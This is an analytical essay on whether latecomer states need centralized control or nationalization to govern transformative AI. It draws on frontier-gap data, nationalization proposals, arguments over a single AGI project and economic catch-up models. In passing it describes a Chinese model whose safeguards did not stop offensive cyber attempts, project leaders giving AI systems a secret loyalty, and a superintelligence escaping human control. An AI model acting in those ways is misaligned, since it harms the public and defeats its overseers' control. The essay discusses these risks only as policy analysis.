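# Do Latecomer States Need Centralized Control to Govern Transformative AI?

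## What the question asks and which states it concerns

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes economies and states about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some people who expect it argue that private firms and ordinary regulators could not manage it, and that a state would need either a monopoly on it or a single authority with tight control. Most states, though, are latecomers. They neither invented modern AI nor host its leading companies, so their firms and institutions must adopt, or catch up with, a technology that others developed first. Earlier latecomers faced a comparable choice of institutions when they built steel mills, computer industries and nuclear reactors. Their record can help settle whether a latecomer needs central control, provided that "control", "success" and "needs" each keep one meaning throughout.

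### How large a change "transformative" means

The grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy has used the term "transformative AI" since 2016 for AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The foundation found that most people underestimated the scale this definition implies, partly because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. To convey that scale, it charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The charts show a far larger change after the first industrial revolution than from the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

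Economists tend to start from what the machines can do. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek report asking contributors to a September 2025 conference to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning millions of systems at or above the level of the brightest people, each working 10 to 100 times faster. One contributor, Ben Jones, argued that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would slow innovation even if machine intelligence were unlimited. A latecomer could therefore have access to transformative systems long before they produced an industrial revolution.

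The word "transformative" is also ambiguous, and its meaning affects which historical precedents are relevant. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compares four definitions and finds all of them somewhat vague. A technology may irreversibly change a single important domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. It may spread through most of the economy, as electricity did, and become what economists call a general-purpose technology. Or it may alter the whole trajectory of human life, which according to the paper only the agricultural and industrial revolutions have done. Nuclear technology never became general-purpose. A government can restrict a technology with few uses and few sites far more easily than one that every business wants to buy, so the nuclear record and the record of electrification or computing are relevant to different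 parts of the AI question.

### Why most countries are latecomers, and why China is a mixed case

The idea of the latecomer comes from economic history, chiefly from Alexander Gerschenkron, who tied a country's institutions to how late it began to industrialize. Nearly every country is a latecomer in AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea, which ranked third. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, and that two of them, the United States and China, hosted 86% of the world's data center capacity. Microsoft also estimated how far each country's best model trailed the frontier, the most advanced models in existence. THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) put China 5.3 months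 behind, South Korea 5.9, France 7.0, the United Kingdom 7.7, Canada 7.8 and Israel 11.6.

Gaps of that size look small next to those of earlier latecomers, who often started decades behind, but they can understate how far behind a country is, because it may have one good model and very little else. García-Herrero and Dutta (2026), in *Programmable Sovereignty*, argue that only the United States and China can hope to control the whole chain of production, from minerals and chips to finished models, and that every other state depends on one or both of them. They call this the "N-2 problem" because it applies to all but two of the world's N states.

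A state that is late to build AI can still be early to use it. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026), 70.1% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI in the first quarter of 2026, the highest share in the world. The United States ranked 21st, at 31.3%. García-Herrero and Dutta cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding for the view that a society's capacity to absorb a general-purpose technology decides its long-run power more reliably than whether it invented the technology. If Ding is right, a latecomer may succeed without ever building a frontier model.

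China fits the category awkwardly. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, by the reckoning of the research group Epoch AI, with Chinese models trailing by seven months on average and never by less than four. Other yardsticks give other distances:

- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind. On the developer's own choice of benchmarks the same model looked only two months behind.
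- Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the best American model just 2.7% ahead in March 2026.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on December 3, 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, stood where a publicly available American model had stood 93 days earlier.

CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that developers could not have practiced on, which is a reason to give its longer estimate some weight. Raschka's figure is seven months newer and concerns a different model, so part of the difference may be real progress. The gap also varies by task. In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network,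 while the strongest American models averaged 28.5.

China is still well ahead of the remaining countries in the number of models it produces and the computing power behind them, although Microsoft estimates that China's best model led South Korea's by less than three weeks. Raschka puts China's best open-weight model about three months ahead of the best American one. China is therefore a latecomer compared with the leading American laboratories but ahead of nearly everyone else. Its experience is that of a very large country catching up from close behind, so governments such as Kenya's or Portugal's can apply its lessons only with caution.

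### Four questions about control

"Centralized control" usually runs together several powers that different people can hold. It helps to ask about them one at a time.

Ownership of AI developers can range from a state monopoly, in which the state or one body it owns is the only permitted developer, to a mix of many private firms, universities and foreign companies.

*Who allocates money and compute?* Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run models. A ministry may decide who gets chips and cheap loans, or banks, investors and cloud companies may decide.

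One national regulator may write the rules for AI, or courts, provinces, professional bodies and regulators for each industry may share the work.

*Who can stop a deployment?* This is the power to keep a system off the market or withdraw it once people are using it.

India centralizes one of these and leaves others dispersed. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) describes how the IndiaAI Mission, a program of about $1.14 billion, puts state money into national compute while private firms such as Sarvam AI develop models. The central government has a large say in allocation but does not own the developers. Some rule-making is also dispersed, since India's state governments and regional institutions often handle questions of language and cultural acceptability. The paper treats a country's control over its AI as a matter of degree, with separate scores for data, compute, models and norms.

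A state can block an AI deployment or acquisition without owning the company involved. According to García-Herrero and Dutta, on June 13, 2026, the US Department of Commerce gave the AI company Anthropic ninety minutes' notice to restrict two of its most capable models to American citizens. Anthropic could not build the access controls in time and withdrew both models worldwide. In January, Chinese authorities had blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup founded in China but incorporated in Singapore.

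The June episode is uncomfortable for latecomers because another government may control their access to AI. Nationalizing every AI developer in, say, Portugal would not have kept the American models running there. A substitute might have reduced the harm, and García-Herrero and Dutta recommend that dependent states pool enough compute to keep essential services going during such a cutoff. Strength in one kind of control also doesn't reliably predict strength in another. Among the seven major economies that García-Herrero and Dutta scored, the European Union was one of the strongest at governing AI and one of the weakest at producing it, while the reverse was true of Taiwan, which dominates the manufacture of advanced chips.

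### Three tasks that control might serve

A government may want these powers for quite different purposes, and an institution that suits one can be bad for another.

Catching up means reaching a level that someone else has already reached. Planning is most plausible here because the planner knows roughly what to aim for, others have already run the failed experiments, and in AI a latecomer can often download a recent model. Latecomers also have a strong motive to catch up. In the volume that Agrawal and colleagues introduce, Athey and Morton model a "double harm" to countries that import AI, in which workers lose jobs to it and foreign suppliers with market power take much of the gain through high prices.

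Inventing at the frontier has no such visible target. Nobody knows which line of research will work, so an authority that backs only one can end up with nothing, although it may also be able to fund a project too large for any one firm. Gul (2026) argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that China would stay in contention if one or two of its companies failed, because dozens are building competitive models. Few planners would have backed the food-delivery company Meituan, yet its LongCat 2.0 was among the three most popular models on one large online marketplace within a month of its release. Meituan was still catching up with American laboratories, and success should be even harder to predict at the frontier, where the target is unknown.

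Preventing harm differs from both because it depends more on the worst developer than on the average one. Central control is therefore appealing, but it is limited, more so for latecomers than for leaders. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, and its developer planned to publish the weights within days. Once they were published, no authority in a third country, however centralized, could have recalled them. A state can still be good at preventing harm without building models near the frontier. Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, call Britain's AI Security Institute the world's leading institution for AI testing, though Microsoft estimated that the best British model was almost eight months behind the frontier.

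### Necessary, helpful, sufficient

Central control was *necessary* for a task if no latecomer could have succeeded at it without that control. It was *sufficient* if every latecomer that had it succeeded. It was *helpful* if a country's outcome under central control (Y₁) was better than the same country's outcome would have been in the same years without it (Y₀).

These claims need different evidence. A single latecomer that succeeded without central control refutes strict necessity, and a single one that centralized and failed refutes strict sufficiency. Neither case shows whether control helped, because that depends on what would have happened under a different policy. Nobody can observe, for example, how South Korea would have fared with different policies in the 1970s. Researchers must estimate this counterfactual using other countries, industries or models, and the estimate is only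 as good as those sources.

A counterexample refutes the claim that central control is necessary only if it concerns the same task and the same kind of control. If private firms built a country's factories with loans that a ministry allocated, state ownership was unnecessary there, but state allocation of credit may still have been necessary. A defender of central control can also narrow the claim, for instance to the poorest latecomers or those in a great hurry, and the counterexample must then come from that group.

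Defenders of the view that latecomers need central control also have a stronger reply, which is that AI may differ from everything before it. A latecomer's success in steel or semiconductors without central control refutes the general rule that latecomers need it, but does not prove that they can manage transformative AI without it. Applying the lesson to AI requires arguing that AI shares the features that made dispersed control workable in the earlier case, such as slow change or mistakes that a government could reverse.

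What governments believed is a separate matter. Ministers have often centralized because they were convinced they had no choice. Archives can document that conviction very well, and it explains why the ministers acted, but it is weak evidence that they were right.

### Traps in reading the record

The most common mistake is to study only the successes. Suppose twenty latecomers centralize and four catch up, while five do not centralize and one catches up. The success rate is one in five in both groups, but someone who reads only about the five successes will find central control in four of them and may well conclude that it explains their success. Studying the sixteen countries that centralized and stayed behind would correct the error, but people write fewer books about them.

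The small number of cases is a harder problem to fix. The seven countries Microsoft identified were the only states with a top-200 model, and they differ in size, wealth, schooling, alliances and access to chips as well as in how much their governments control. With so few cases, several explanations will fit equally well. Governments also copy one another, so the cases are not independent, and two countries with the same planning agency may count as closer to one case than two.

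Why a state centralized in the first place also matters. Nagar and Eaves retell an example from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. After the Black Death made labor scarce across Europe, lords in the East used their power to hold down wages and serfdom grew stronger, while feudalism weakened in the West. The shock was much the same, but the two regions already had slightly different institutions. A state's response to a new technology likewise depends on its earlier institutions, so a later difference in wealth may be due as much to those institutions as to the response.

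War and the threat of war make this worse. A government that fears invasion is likely to take control of industry, but also to raise taxes, suppress consumption, work people harder and accept help from a powerful ally. If output then rises, observers will credit central control, though the threat or the ally's help may have caused the rise. Central control can also look worse than it is when a state adopts it because it is already losing, too late to prevent collapse. A fairer test compares threatened states that centralized with equally threatened states that did not, but there are few such pairs.

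## The case for a single authority over advanced AI

Fear of a rival also underlies the best-known forecast of a government takeover of AI. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all the work people can do. He thought AGI might be followed by superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, and that no startup could handle it. By 2026 a US senator, two economists and several technologists and journalists had also proposed public ownership of AI companies, often for reasons that had little to do with foreign rivals.

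### From a public stake to a monopoly

Under the mildest plans, a soft form of nationalization, the state gains influence through contracts, access rules, security requirements or shares while the firms stay mostly private. An essay at Tech Policy Press discusses state holdings of 1, 2 or 5 percent. The public would receive some of the profits but, if the stakes were strictly passive, would have no say over what the models produce.

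Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in shares to a public fund (Fortune, 2026). That is about as far as soft nationalization can go, since private owners would keep half of each company and the three would still compete. President Trump had some sympathy for the idea. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, which is hostile to both men's positions, opens with Trump's remark in June 2026 that the two were in some ways not "that far apart" on economics.

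Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, argued in May 2026 for nationalizing parts of the AI industry or putting much of its equity under public ownership. DBS's *AI and National Interest with Dr. Anthony Annett* lists public safety, strategic importance and a fair distribution of the gains among their reasons. Their proposal could be soft nationalization or full state ownership, depending on the size of the public stake.

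Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, explicitly call for full government ownership of the two companies, but only if investors give up on them first. They would split each company into a research arm, run like a national laboratory, and a computing arm, run like a water or power utility. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to seize the AI companies whether or not investors give up on them, and to pay their owners nothing. The government would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense.

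Owning some companies doesn't give the state a monopoly, and Schneier and Sanders expect that other private labs may continue. *An international project to develop AGI*, a plan from the research group Forethought, instead proposes a monopoly that leaves the laboratories in private hands. Nine founding countries would ban large training runs outside a joint project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The plan's author has since become more hesitant about it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve the problem of making AI systems behave as intended.

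A government could also create a monopoly without buying or seizing anything. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the Defense Production Act appears to let the president control the distribution of essential materials and services. If the government claimed enough of the country's compute for its own project, nobody else could train a frontier model. People disagree about whether Congress and the courts would tolerate that.

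*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes the most extreme version, in which the US government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to establish sole control over AI development everywhere. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, based the scenario on accounts by Aschenbrenner and by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, but consider it unacceptably dangerous.

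### Would one project be safer?

The safety argument for a single project starts with competition, which gives a developer that fears being overtaken reason to release early, test less and keep going when it should stop. Schneier and Sanders cite OpenAI and Anthropic as examples, saying that people who feared unrestrained corporate AI founded both companies and that market incentives then turned them into corporate giants. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, this pressure would matter most once the leading developer's systems reached some critical level. The developer might then need time to test extra safeguards but not dare to take it with a less careful competitor close behind.

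Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the argument in detail in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They accept that merging the Western projects would reduce racing among them, but doubt the reduction would be large, because teams within one project can race each other. Competitors also have reasons to scrutinize one another's systems and publish safety research, and a government can regulate several firms without merging them.

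Pooling American compute in a single project might lengthen the US lead over China and leave more time for a pause later. But it might also add bureaucracy, reduce innovation and prompt China to pool its own compute. If the project's public purpose were to beat China, stopping it might be politically hard, even with a comfortable lead.

This reply is weak because it relies on regulation. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier development, an order requiring companies to share safety-test results, was no longer in force by early 2025. Hadshar and Davidson concede that rules may well fail to slow the race. This strengthens the case for a single project, but perhaps only slightly, because a government that cannot regulate five companies may not be able to run one project safely either.

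Another argument for centralizing is that even careful developers make mistakes, so each additional project is another chance to build something disastrous. This is most worrying if one failure is enough for disaster, for instance because attacking with AI turns out to be much easier than defending with it. If other projects could contain a rogue system, having several would provide some protection. Merging projects may also make the remaining one more dangerous, because it removes outsiders with the skill to notice that something is wrong. Hadshar and Davidson think that the leaders of a single project could more easily give its systems a secret loyalty to themselves, since fewer independent experts could expose it.

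The need for secrecy is a stronger argument for a single project. A model's weights, its trained parameters, are files that a thief can copy. If several companies hold them, each has its own defenses, and any of these may fail. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation finding that companies may be unable to protect weights from determined foreign states without government help.

But the government could help without a merger. Washington could provide security to several companies, or set a high standard and leave them to meet it. A single project would also be a more tempting target, and a very large one would have more staff and buildings to protect. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that its weights would be harder to steal but that China would try harder to steal them, and they cannot say which effect is larger. They expect centralization to protect weights better against weaker thieves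 than against China. Bostrom thinks an international project would face an extra difficulty because it might have to vet staff from nearly 200 countries.

### Does so much power belong with the state?

The remaining argument is that only a state can legitimately hold such power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) takes this argument furthest. It argues that if the first AGI improved itself quickly enough, the organization that controlled it could gain such a lead over everyone else that it became, in effect, a world government. Company boards were not designed to govern political power, and a chief executive whose AI obeyed them personally might simply ignore the board. The paper therefore favors a government-led project over a private one. But the same reasoning also counts against a national monopoly. The paper favors several democratic governments over one, because the others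 could resist if one of them turned authoritarian.

Hadshar and Davidson rest most of their case on this danger. A single American project would have no western competitor and therefore little commercial reason to sell its best systems to anyone else. It would also be much closer to the president than any of several companies could be. Its founders could build in checks and balances, but those would depend on policy and so would be easier to reverse than competition. The Manhattan Project, which enthusiasts like to cite as a precedent, is not encouraging here. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and that Harry Truman, as vice president, did not learn of it until President Roosevelt died.

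Bostrom proposes an alternative called open global investment, in which one or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares widely across borders, including to foreign governments. The host government would set safety rules and could block a dangerous release, but would promise not to confiscate the company. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several.

Bostrom directs his fairness argument at people who assume that public ownership is more inclusive. An American national project would give no ownership or influence to 95.8% of the world's population. The Gini coefficient runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person has everything. It would be about 0.96 if 4.2% of humanity shared control equally and everyone else had none, compared with Bostrom's estimate of 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide stock ownership. Both are dismal, as Bostrom more or less grants,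 and people in poor countries would have very little influence under either arrangement. Foreign shareholders would also have limited protection, because the host government could still restrict sales abroad. For example, owning shares in Anthropic would not have kept its models available to foreigners in June 2026.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, raises a historical objection that draws on Friedrich Hayek's 1944 critique of central planning. For decades the Civil Aeronautics Board regulated American airline routes and prices. When the economist Alfred Kahn joined it in the late 1970s, he concluded that it served the existing airlines so thoroughly that only abolishing it would work. Thierer finds the same pattern in a century of communications regulation, in which licenses and price controls created protected monopolies. More recently, the Trump administration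 used its special share in U.S. Steel, a small stake of the kind now under discussion for AI, to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

These cases show how officials can come to protect the firms they oversee, and how even a small holding can become a political tool. They are less relevant to disasters. Someone who fears that AI is moving too fast may see a monopoly's caution and sluggishness as an advantage, even though they are bad for airlines. The Civil Aeronautics Board also owned no airlines, so its record is evidence against detailed regulation at least as much as against public ownership. Nor can these examples show how often public control works, since Thierer picked failures. The same problem applies to Schneier and Sanders, who pick successes, crediting American national laboratories with major advances in spaceflight, telecommunications and nuclear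 power.

Objections come from the left as well as from defenders of the market. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) argues that public ownership would not by itself take control of AI away from elites.

Hadshar and Davidson judge that a single western project would probably do more harm than good, though they stress how unsure they are. They also think the gap between a good and a bad version of either arrangement is much larger than the gap between the two arrangements. Their judgment rests partly on their belief that the chance of catastrophe from AI systems with the wrong goals is below 10%, which readers may not share. Someone who puts that chance much higher would have reason to give more weight to pauses and less to the risk of coups.

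Even so, a higher estimate doesn't necessarily justify a national monopoly. Barnett and Scher think human extinction is a likely result of current trends, yet they rate the US National Project as high-risk for loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule. Its one clear advantage over today's light regulation is a lower risk that criminals or terrorists will misuse AI. They prefer an international agreement to halt frontier development, enforced largely by monitoring advanced chips. Such an agreement would involve strict central control, but its purpose would be to stop development, and no government would need to own a laboratory.

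Some advocates would argue that the debate is pointless because centralization is coming anyway, as training costs keep rising and governments will not leave such a weapon in private hands. Hadshar and Davidson answer that rising costs lead to fewer projects but not necessarily to one, since a market can support two developers if its revenue is more than double the cost of training. Governments can also get what they need through contracts, as they do from arms manufacturers. So far, events fit that answer fairly well. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in June 2026, found that soft nationalization was already underway in the United States but formal nationalization was not close. It predicted that Washington would begin with reporting and testing, then attach conditions to training and release, then draw the labs into classified work, and seriously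 consider a takeover only if those steps failed or a crisis struck.

### What changes for a latecomer

Nearly all of these arguments are about the United States. In practice, Hadshar and Davidson use "western" to mean American. Hastings-Woodhouse designs safeguards for a US government project, and Thierer worries about American leadership in technology. Most of the safety case for a single project is much weaker for a latecomer state.

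If South Korea merged all its AI developers, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek would keep racing much as before, because South Korean competition was never their main reason for hurrying. Better security for South Korean weights would do little to prevent misuse if anyone could download an equally strong Chinese model for free. The South Korean state would have taken responsibility for the technology but would control only the small part of it that Koreans had built. Most latecomers could not carry out such a merger at all, because they have at most one developer near the frontier.

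Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, responds to Baig and Annett's comparison of AI to nuclear technology. A government can fence a reactor and inspect a uranium plant, but it "cannot ring-fence what has already leaked into millions of laptops." Khanna grants that the comparison partly holds for the most powerful models. But Singapore builds applications on other people's models, and its economy depends on foreign investment and open competition. State domination of that industry would scare off investors and reduce competition while adding very little safety.

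American control could make containment harder still for everyone else. The Cairo Review warned that each time Washington restricts a model at short notice, it gives foreign governments and companies more reason to choose Chinese open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. A latecomer that switches depends less on Washington, but its own government cannot withdraw the models either.

Proposals written for latecomers tend to start from their dependence on other countries. Schneier (2026), in *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI*, asks whether Canada's planned $2 billion of spending on "sovereign" compute will benefit Canadians or go to American technology companies. The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* recommends that the Australian government buy a large enough stake in a local developer to keep the company's model weights and decisions in Australia. The government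 would become the company's main customer, and agencies with sensitive data would use a model on Australian servers that no foreign order could switch off.

These are reasonable responses to a real vulnerability, but a monopoly would add nothing to them. A public laboratory or a part-owned company can provide a backup while private and foreign suppliers continue to operate. A monopoly would again leave the country dependent on a single supplier, a domestic one that might be worse than the foreign firms it replaced.

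The safety argument seems to require that a single authority control frontier AI, which would leave nearly every latecomer under someone else's control. Under Forethought's plan, the eight founders other than the United States would together hold 15% of the equity. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, half of it in equal shares and half by population. To remain in good standing, a country could not train very large models without permission, and one that broke this rule would lose all AI-related trade. A latecomer might sensibly accept those terms in return for safety and a share of the profits. But it would be giving up central control of its own, and the case for that is quite different from the case for nationalizing its laboratories.

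### What a latecomer can still control

The best reply for central control is that a latecomer doesn't need to own or contain the models, because it can control what happens on its own territory. Large data centers are hard to hide, and they need land, power and imported chips. A government can require a license to build one, inspect what runs there and cut the power in an emergency. It can prevent foreign companies from selling AI services that break its rules, a power Bostrom says other governments would keep even if one American company led the world. It can also decide whether hospitals, banks, power grids and ministries may use a given system.

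Bostrom describes a way to extend this influence abroad. Each country in a group would hold a cryptographic key, and the leading company's data centers would run only while enough of those countries kept sending approval. Stopping the data centers would take several countries acting together. The leading state would have to agree to this arrangement, which is hard to imagine at present. A latecomer that hosts some of the company's data centers has a cruder version of the same power, since it could seize them as a last resort.

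These controls work much better on some systems than on others. Schneier and Sanders note that the largest free models need private clouds or high-end servers, while smaller ones run on a laptop or even a phone. A licensing authority could therefore supervise a model that serves a million customers, but it would struggle to find a small one on somebody's hard drive. It also could not stop a cyberattack launched from a data center abroad. If developers learn to train powerful models with far fewer chips, a possibility Barnett and Scher raise, control over compute will be less effective everywhere.

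Even with those gaps, the reply supports much of the case. It justifies public power over allocation, rules and deployment, but not over ownership. It is less clear whether one body should hold all that power. In an emergency, a single office that can order a shutdown within hours has an obvious advantage over a committee of ministries. For routine decisions, though, a medical regulator probably knows more about diagnostic software than a national AI authority would, and the two can coexist.

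### An example with ten projects

A latecomer gains little by merging its own laboratories. Suppose that ten projects exist worldwide and that each has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%. If a latecomer merges three of these projects into one that also carries a 2% risk, eight projects remain and the chance falls to 1 − 0.98⁸, or 14.9%.

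A reduction of 3.4 percentage points is worth having, if the assumptions hold. But three projects in ten is a generous estimate of a latecomer's share, and most of the danger comes from the seven projects it cannot control. Even if it closed all three of its projects, the risk would be 13.2%. The 2% figure is invented, and the result also depends on how the risks relate to each other and how the merger affects the projects involved.

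| Assumption | Risk with three separate projects | Risk after the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Every project has an independent 2% risk | 18.3% | 14.9% |
| About half of each project's 2% risk comes from one cause common to all | 10.6% | 8.7% |
| All of the 2% risk comes from one cause common to all | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| The latecomer's projects have a 0.5% risk each, before and after merging | 14.5% | 13.6% |
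| The merged project has a 6% risk | 18.3% | 18.4% |

Correlation matters because developers use similar methods, hire from the same pool of people and learn from each other's published work. If a flaw in those shared methods causes the disaster, it will be present whether there are eight projects or ten, so the merger would not reduce the risk. The latecomer's projects may also be less dangerous than the leaders' because they are less capable, so merging them may lower the risk by less than one percentage point.

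The merged project might be safer than the original projects if it pooled their safety staff and no longer had to beat a domestic competitor. It might also be more dangerous, either because it lost outside scrutiny, as Hadshar and Davidson argue, or because it was larger and more ambitious. In this example, the merger stops being worthwhile once the merged project's risk exceeds 5.9%, about three times the risk of each original project.

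Controls on compute and deployment instead reduce the chance that a disaster somewhere in the world harms the latecomer's own people. If ten projects stayed independent, controls that spared the country from about one disaster in five would protect its citizens as well as the merger would. That seems achievable for accidents with systems installed in hospitals or power grids. The controls would offer much less protection against an engineered pandemic or a superintelligence that escaped human control, because either could cross borders.

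## Economic models of catching up

Economists argued for strong direction of latecomer economies long before anyone proposed it for AI, because they worried about a shortage of capital. Their argument goes back to a 1951 essay by the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, in which he asked how backward European countries had industrialized without the savings, skills and entrepreneurs that Britain had started with. Later economists turned parts of his answer into equations, which make it easier to see when central direction should help a latecomer and when it should harm one.

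### Gerschenkron's substitutes

A country that industrializes late can borrow techniques already developed elsewhere. The further behind it is, the more it can borrow, and the harder it becomes for its government to defend doing nothing. In *Alexander Gerschenkron*, Fishlow (2003) describes how the tension between visible development abroad and stagnation at home pushes countries to create new institutions.

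But late starters needed a great deal of money at once to use the techniques they borrowed. They tended to build bigger plants than the pioneers had, use more machinery per worker, and make steel and machines before consumer goods. An English mill owner could start small and reinvest the profits, but a blast furnace had to be complete before it earned anything.

Private investors in a backward country were poorly placed to finance industry. Capital was scarce and scattered, many people distrusted industry, and few had the experience to run a large firm. Some other institution had to collect the money and decide where it went, and Gerschenkron thought that which institution did this depended on how backward the country was. *Backwardness and the Role of Banking in Nineteenth-Century European Industrialization* (Good 1973) describes a sequence that begins with England, where factories financed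 themselves. In Germany, which started later, banks raised the capital and supplied some of the business judgment. Russia was so far behind that only the state could begin the process, partly by holding down consumption to raise saving. As Russia became less backward, banks would take over from the state, and firms would eventually manage without either, but the revolution of 1917 cut this sequence short.

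Gerschenkron's argument is mainly about who allocates capital, since the Russian state supplied money and what he called "less decentralized and better informed entrepreneurial guidance". It does not imply that a latecomer's state must own its industry. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, Gerschenkron (1962) claimed only that industrialization had taken a different course in backward countries "in a number of important historical instances". He was arguing against Marx's idea that an advanced country shows a backward one its future, which he thought was at best half true. A rule that every latecomer must repeat Russia's path would be open to much the same objection.

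The idea of a substitute even suggests that the state is not strictly necessary. If German banks could replace the savings of English mill owners, and the Russian state could replace German banks, then something else might replace the state, such as a foreign investor or a development bank willing to put up enough money.

Tests of the hypothesis have given mixed results. Good's figures for banks in eight European countries included evidence both for and against it, while *Financing late industrialisation* (Suesse and Grigoriadis, 2025) found that Russian factories with better access to the State Bank grew faster. Fishlow makes the more basic criticism that Gerschenkron paid too little attention to the classes and interests competing to control the state. Gerschenkron also built his theory mostly on successes, and although he treated Austria as a failure, it was never central to his account.

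### Why adopting and inventing call for different firms

In *Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth*, Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti (2006) model how the best policy changes as a country catches up. Firms can improve by adopting techniques from the frontier or by inventing their own. Adoption depends mostly on investment, because new technology comes with new equipment that even a mediocre manager can install. Invention depends much more on having a good manager.

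The conflict between the two comes from limits on borrowing. *Growing and Slowing Down Like China* (Zilibotti, 2017) presents a version in which each manager works for two periods and nobody knows who is able until the first is over. Young managers have no savings and cannot borrow much, so they run small projects. Older managers can invest past profits in large ones. After the first period, a firm's backers must decide whether to keep a manager who has turned out to be mediocre.

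Suppose half of all managers are able. If backers dismiss mediocre managers instead of keeping everyone, the share of firms run by able managers rises from 50% to 62.5%, but the share run by older managers with large projects falls from 50% to 25%. The country then invents more and adopts less technology, and whether it benefits depends on how much it still has to adopt.

Government policy affects the decision through the profits of existing firms. Barriers to new competitors raise those profits, which helps the firms borrow and invest. In a poor country, this may correct a credit market failure, since backers might otherwise dismiss experienced managers too soon. Closer to the frontier, the same barriers keep weak managers in place when the country needs better ones.

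### A worked example

Zilibotti reduces all this to one equation. Let a be the country's technology as a share of the frontier, so that a = 1 means it has caught up. Then

next period's a = (h + k × a) / (1 + g)

where h measures adoption, k measures how well the country builds on what it already knows, and g is the growth of the frontier. Adoption draws on the whole frontier, so h stands alone. Invention draws on the country's own knowledge, so k multiplies a. The division by 1 + g is there because the frontier has moved on in the meantime.

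In this example, the frontier grows by 5% per period. Under protection, h = 0.15 and k = 0.85, and under competition, h = 0.10 and k = 0.95. These numbers are invented for illustration. The example also lets the government choose directly between the two regimes, whereas in the full model it can only influence the backers' decision.

A country at 0.20 reaches 0.305 in the next period with protection and 0.276 with competition. The two policies give the same result at 0.50, which is the difference between the two values of h divided by the difference between the two values of k (0.05/0.10). A country at 0.70 reaches 0.710 with protection and 0.729 with competition.

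A country stops catching up when next period's a equals this period's, which happens at h/(1.05 − k). This is 0.15/0.20, or 0.75, with protection and 0.10/0.10, or 1, with competition. A country that stalls at 0.75 still grows 5% per period, as fast as the frontier, but never closes the gap.

| Period | Always protect | Always compete | Protect for four periods, then compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
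| 1 | 0.305 | 0.276 | 0.305 |
| 5 | 0.559 | 0.515 | 0.560 |
| 10 | 0.684 | 0.706 | 0.733 |
| 20 | 0.742 | 0.892 | 0.902 |
| Long run | 0.750 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The country that switches does best, but its lead over the country that never protected its firms shrinks to one percentage point by period 20. Its lead over the country that never stopped protecting them is 16 points by then and 25 in the long run. With these numbers, protection helps but isn't necessary, and keeping it too long is much worse than never starting. Early protection does bring the country past the halfway mark one period sooner, which might matter a lot to people in a poor country, since a period is half of a manager's career.

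The result depends on the numbers used, and part of it is assumed, since Zilibotti chooses conditions under which a competitive country reaches the frontier. If that country adopted much less, with h at 0.05, it would stall at 0.50, and protection would be better at every point short of the frontier. This case would apply to a country whose firms can hardly adopt anything without help.

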